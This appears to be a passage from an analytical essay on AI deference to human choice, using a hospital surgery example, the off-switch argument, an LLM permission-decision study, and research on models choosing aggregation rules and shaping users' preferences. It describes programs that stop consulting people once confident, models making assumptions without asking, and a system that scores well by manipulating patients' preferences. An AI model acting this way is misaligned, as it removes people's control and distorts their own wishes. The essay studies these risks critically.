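When the person can still answer, there is a mathematical argument that a program unsure of her preferences should let her decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, trace the argument to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who imagined a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a human switch it off.

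Let *U* be the value to a patient of having the operation, minus the value to her of not having it. The program doesn't know *U*, but has probabilities for its possible values. If it books the operation at once, the expected gain is E[*U*], the average of those values. If it drops the idea, the gain is 0. If it proposes the operation to a patient who judges perfectly, she accepts when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative, so she gets whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That can't be worse than *U* and can't be worse than 0, whatever *U* turns out to be, so the same holds on average:

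E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

In the hospital where half the patients resemble Ana and half resemble Ben, *U* is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 for patients like Ana and 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for those like Ben. Booking the operation for everyone has an expected gain of 0.075. Letting each patient decide has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The difference of 0.025 is the value of the information in the patient's answer.

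The gain disappears if the program is certain whether *U* is positive or negative. Designers who want a system to accept human control therefore have a reason to keep it uncertain about what people want. But in this argument, Ana's decision matters only as a source of information, so a program that could predict her answer perfectly would gain nothing by asking. Someone who thinks the decision is hers by right needs a different argument, as French did when he objected to experts who predict how the public would vote.

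### Mistakes, costs and unsettled preferences

Suppose patients choose wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind they are. Those who err get the worse of *U* and 0, which averages −0.025. Letting them decide now has an expected gain of

(1 − *e*) × 0.10 + *e* × (−0.025) = 0.10 − 0.125*e*

This exceeds the 0.075 from booking at once only if *e* is below 0.20. If 95 patients in 100 resembled Ben, that limit would be about 0.013. So the more confident the program is, the fewer mistakes are needed for it to take over. That would be acceptable if its confidence were always justified, but when it isn't, the program overrules the people who could have corrected it.

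Assuming a constant error rate makes people look somewhat worse at deciding than they are, because they tend to make mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and those mistakes do little harm. Benavoli and colleagues use more realistic models of limited rationality. They prove that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human, but will stay under an imperfect human's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utilities instead of relying on a single best estimate. The robot also has to learn how often she errs, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it can't tell her mistakes from unusual preferences by her behaviour alone.

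Asking also takes the patient's time and may worry her. If that lowers her utility by more than 0.025, the program should, on this reasoning, book the operation without asking. One question about surgery will rarely lower it that much, but fifty questions a day about trivial matters might. So many questions could also make her careless, which would raise *e* for the questions that matter.

The argument is least useful when *U* isn't settled. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has to choose between two options she finds incomparable. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a program that assumes she has a complete ranking will count this as error. It would then have less reason to consult her, although she has made no mistake. They propose letting people say they can't choose, which avoids the false inference but leaves open what the program should do next. It could pick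 either option and say so if the choice is reversible, but waiting would be safer if the choice is about surgery.

They also discuss a different kind of rule, which gives a person's instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task. No expected benefit could then outweigh the instruction, however confident the program was and however often she had been wrong before. The drawback is that the program would also stop when stopping was a mistake. But her authority would not depend on the quality of her judgement, whereas under the argument from information it does.

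### An assistant that answers permission requests

Phone owners often have to decide whether an app may use their camera, microphone or contacts. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could make these decisions for them. They asked 307 people in the United States and Britain to describe their attitude to sharing personal information, and then to allow or deny a series of requests from well-known apps. They also gave each person's description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it decide the same requests.

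Its decisions matched the users' own 70.42 percent of the time with a description and 66.49 percent without one. Agreement ranged from 22 to 100 percent across users. The description lowered agreement for some of them, often because they had written one thing and then done another.

A mismatch between the model's decision and the user's might be the user's mistake, so the researchers showed participants up to eight of the model's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model had allowed what the user denied, or the reverse. Users accepted the model's decision in 48.61 percent of these cases, rejected it in 42.06 percent and were unsure about the rest. The researchers then calculated an adjusted score that counted accepted decisions as successes. For requests that named only an app and a permission, the model had matched 70.98 percent of users' decisions, and users accepted its decision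 in 54.87 percent of the mismatches, so the adjusted score is 70.98 + 0.5487 × 29.02 = 86.90 percent.

| Kind of request | Matched the user | Score after users' feedback | Score by the researchers' own standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| App and permission only | 70.98 | 86.90 | – |
| A matter of taste | 65.94 | 79.95 | – |
| Essential to what the user is doing | 91.42 | 94.50 | 99.02 |
| Unnecessary or unrelated to the app | 55.25 | 78.85 | 93.48 |

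Groschupp and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate between 79 and 99 percent, but the two ends of that range come from different standards. Users' feedback supports a range of about 79 to 95 percent, while the 99 percent is based on the researchers' view of which requests a user ought to allow. The adjusted score also can't be lower than the original, because it keeps every match and adds some of the disputes.

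It is hard to tell whether the users who changed their minds had learned something or had only been persuaded by a fluent explanation, because they read the model's reasons before answering. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correctness from persuasiveness. Some details suggest learning. Users accepted about 60 percent of the decisions in which the model denied something they had allowed, but only 27 percent of those in which it allowed something they had denied, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they read. When they accepted a disputed decision, they often said that the model had accounted for how the app works, which they may not have known.

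But people may also be embarrassed to defend a careless choice against a cautious one, which would produce the same difference. A better test would be to give some users an argument for allowing a request and others an equally good argument for denying it. If both arguments persuaded users equally often, acceptance would be weak evidence of what users want. The researchers could also ask again a month later, without any explanation.

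The study offers a practical way to limit what the model does unasked. The researchers tested a rule under which the model allows a request only when its confidence is 100 percent, denies one when its confidence is at least 50 percent, and leaves the rest to the user. By their calculation, the model would decide 64 percent of requests and never allow one that the user had denied, but about 30 percent of its decisions would block something the user wanted. A designer who chooses these limits has decided that a data leak is much worse than an app that doesn't work, and some users would disagree.

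### Choices that stated preferences don't determine

Everything a person has told a program about her preferences may not be enough for it to choose for her. Two studies from August 2026 examined what language models do in that situation.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on questions that the rankings they were given sometimes couldn't answer. Suppose Ana ranks four books from *a*, her favourite, down to *d*. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have *a* and *d* or *b* and *c*, because it doesn't show whether getting her favourite matters more to her than avoiding her least favourite. The models almost always chose the set with the single best item, even over a set of 20 other items, and rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

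Models were far less accurate on questions without a definite answer than on questions with one, and in several settings their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped, but it also led one model to choose that option when the answer was clear. Hosseini and colleagues tested only what models answer. A model that could buy the books might behave differently, but the results give no reason to think it would ask first.

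In the second study, *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three newer models the ratings of two people who had to share one of five options. In one case, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4. Option C has the highest total, 10 against 8 for D, but D has a higher lowest rating, 4 against 1 for C. Maximizing the total and maximizing the lowest rating are both reasonable rules, and the ratings don't determine which one to use.

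Du varied the part of the prompt about who should choose the rule. The table gives percentages for cases where the two rules favoured different options.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picked an option when the prompt didn't say who chooses the rule | 93.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Picked an option when the users kept that choice | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked an option when the users left it to the model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
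| Of those last picks, share with the highest total: random ratings | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| The same share: real film ratings | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

The second row mainly shows that the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to consult the users if reasonable approaches led to different choices. They did this well, explaining what each rule would recommend and asking which to use. The first row matters more in practice, because the models chose the rule themselves by default, and few people who ask for a restaurant recommendation think to say who should choose it.

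Users also don't know what they will get if they leave the choice to a model. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told to, but they favoured different outcomes when not told which rule to use, and repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8 to 20 percent of cases. Du's tasks were artificial, with two people and explicit numbers on a scale that both were assumed to use in the same way. Real groups give vaguer information, which leaves a model even more to decide.

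### Systems that help form the preferences they serve

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's preferences stay fixed while a system infers them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems people use every day also help to form those preferences. They draw on the evidence that people construct preferences while answering questions, and on research into social media. In one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised. The first result concerns mood more than preference, but the second suggests that a system can affect what people care about.

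A system's ability to change people's preferences undermines the argument for letting them decide. Suppose the hospital's program persuades Ana to lower her utility for life with her condition from 0.95 to 0.70. She then accepts the operation, which gains her 0.20 by her new utilities but loses her 0.05 by her old ones. If developers reward the program for patients' satisfaction afterwards, it can score well by changing patients' preferences rather than serving the patients, even if it asks permission every time.

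Under one cautious standard, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The operation fails this test for Ana because of the 0.05. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so a system that followed the standard would often do nothing. They also think nobody can build a system that people use constantly without being influenced by it.

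They propose instead that the system should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments. If *D*ₜ measures that conflict at time *t*, the designer requires that

Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ ε

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later conflict counts, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. A video service that kept someone watching past the bedtime she had set herself would use up this allowance night after night. Another limit concerns how far she would reject the whole course of events when she looks back on it. The remaining limits are meant to keep her beliefs accurate, to prevent manipulation, and to preserve her ability to act when the future is uncertain.

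The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and its limits are hard to measure. Ana's approval in hindsight is an especially weak safeguard on its own, since a system that had changed her thoroughly enough would have it. Somebody also has to set ε, and a company that profits from people's attention has a motive to set it high.

Some precautions don't require the full theory. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what a program does from how designers arrange the interaction, including how the program frames options and asks questions. Designers can test that arrangement directly. The hospital could randomly assign patients different but equivalent wordings and see whether more patients have surgery with one than with another. It could also record Ana's utilities before the program recommends anything, and let her say in advance what kinds of influence she accepts, perhaps facts about her prognosis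 but no appeals to fear.

The earlier record would help distinguish correction from persuasion. If the program shows Ana that her condition becomes severe in 30 percent of patients like her, not 5 percent, her values for the mild and severe forms imply that 0.95 should fall to 0.85. If she ends the conversation at 0.70, the new risk information explains only 0.10 of the 0.25 drop. She may have thought harder about what severe illness would be like, or the program may have worn her down. The surgeon should find out which of these happened before he operates.
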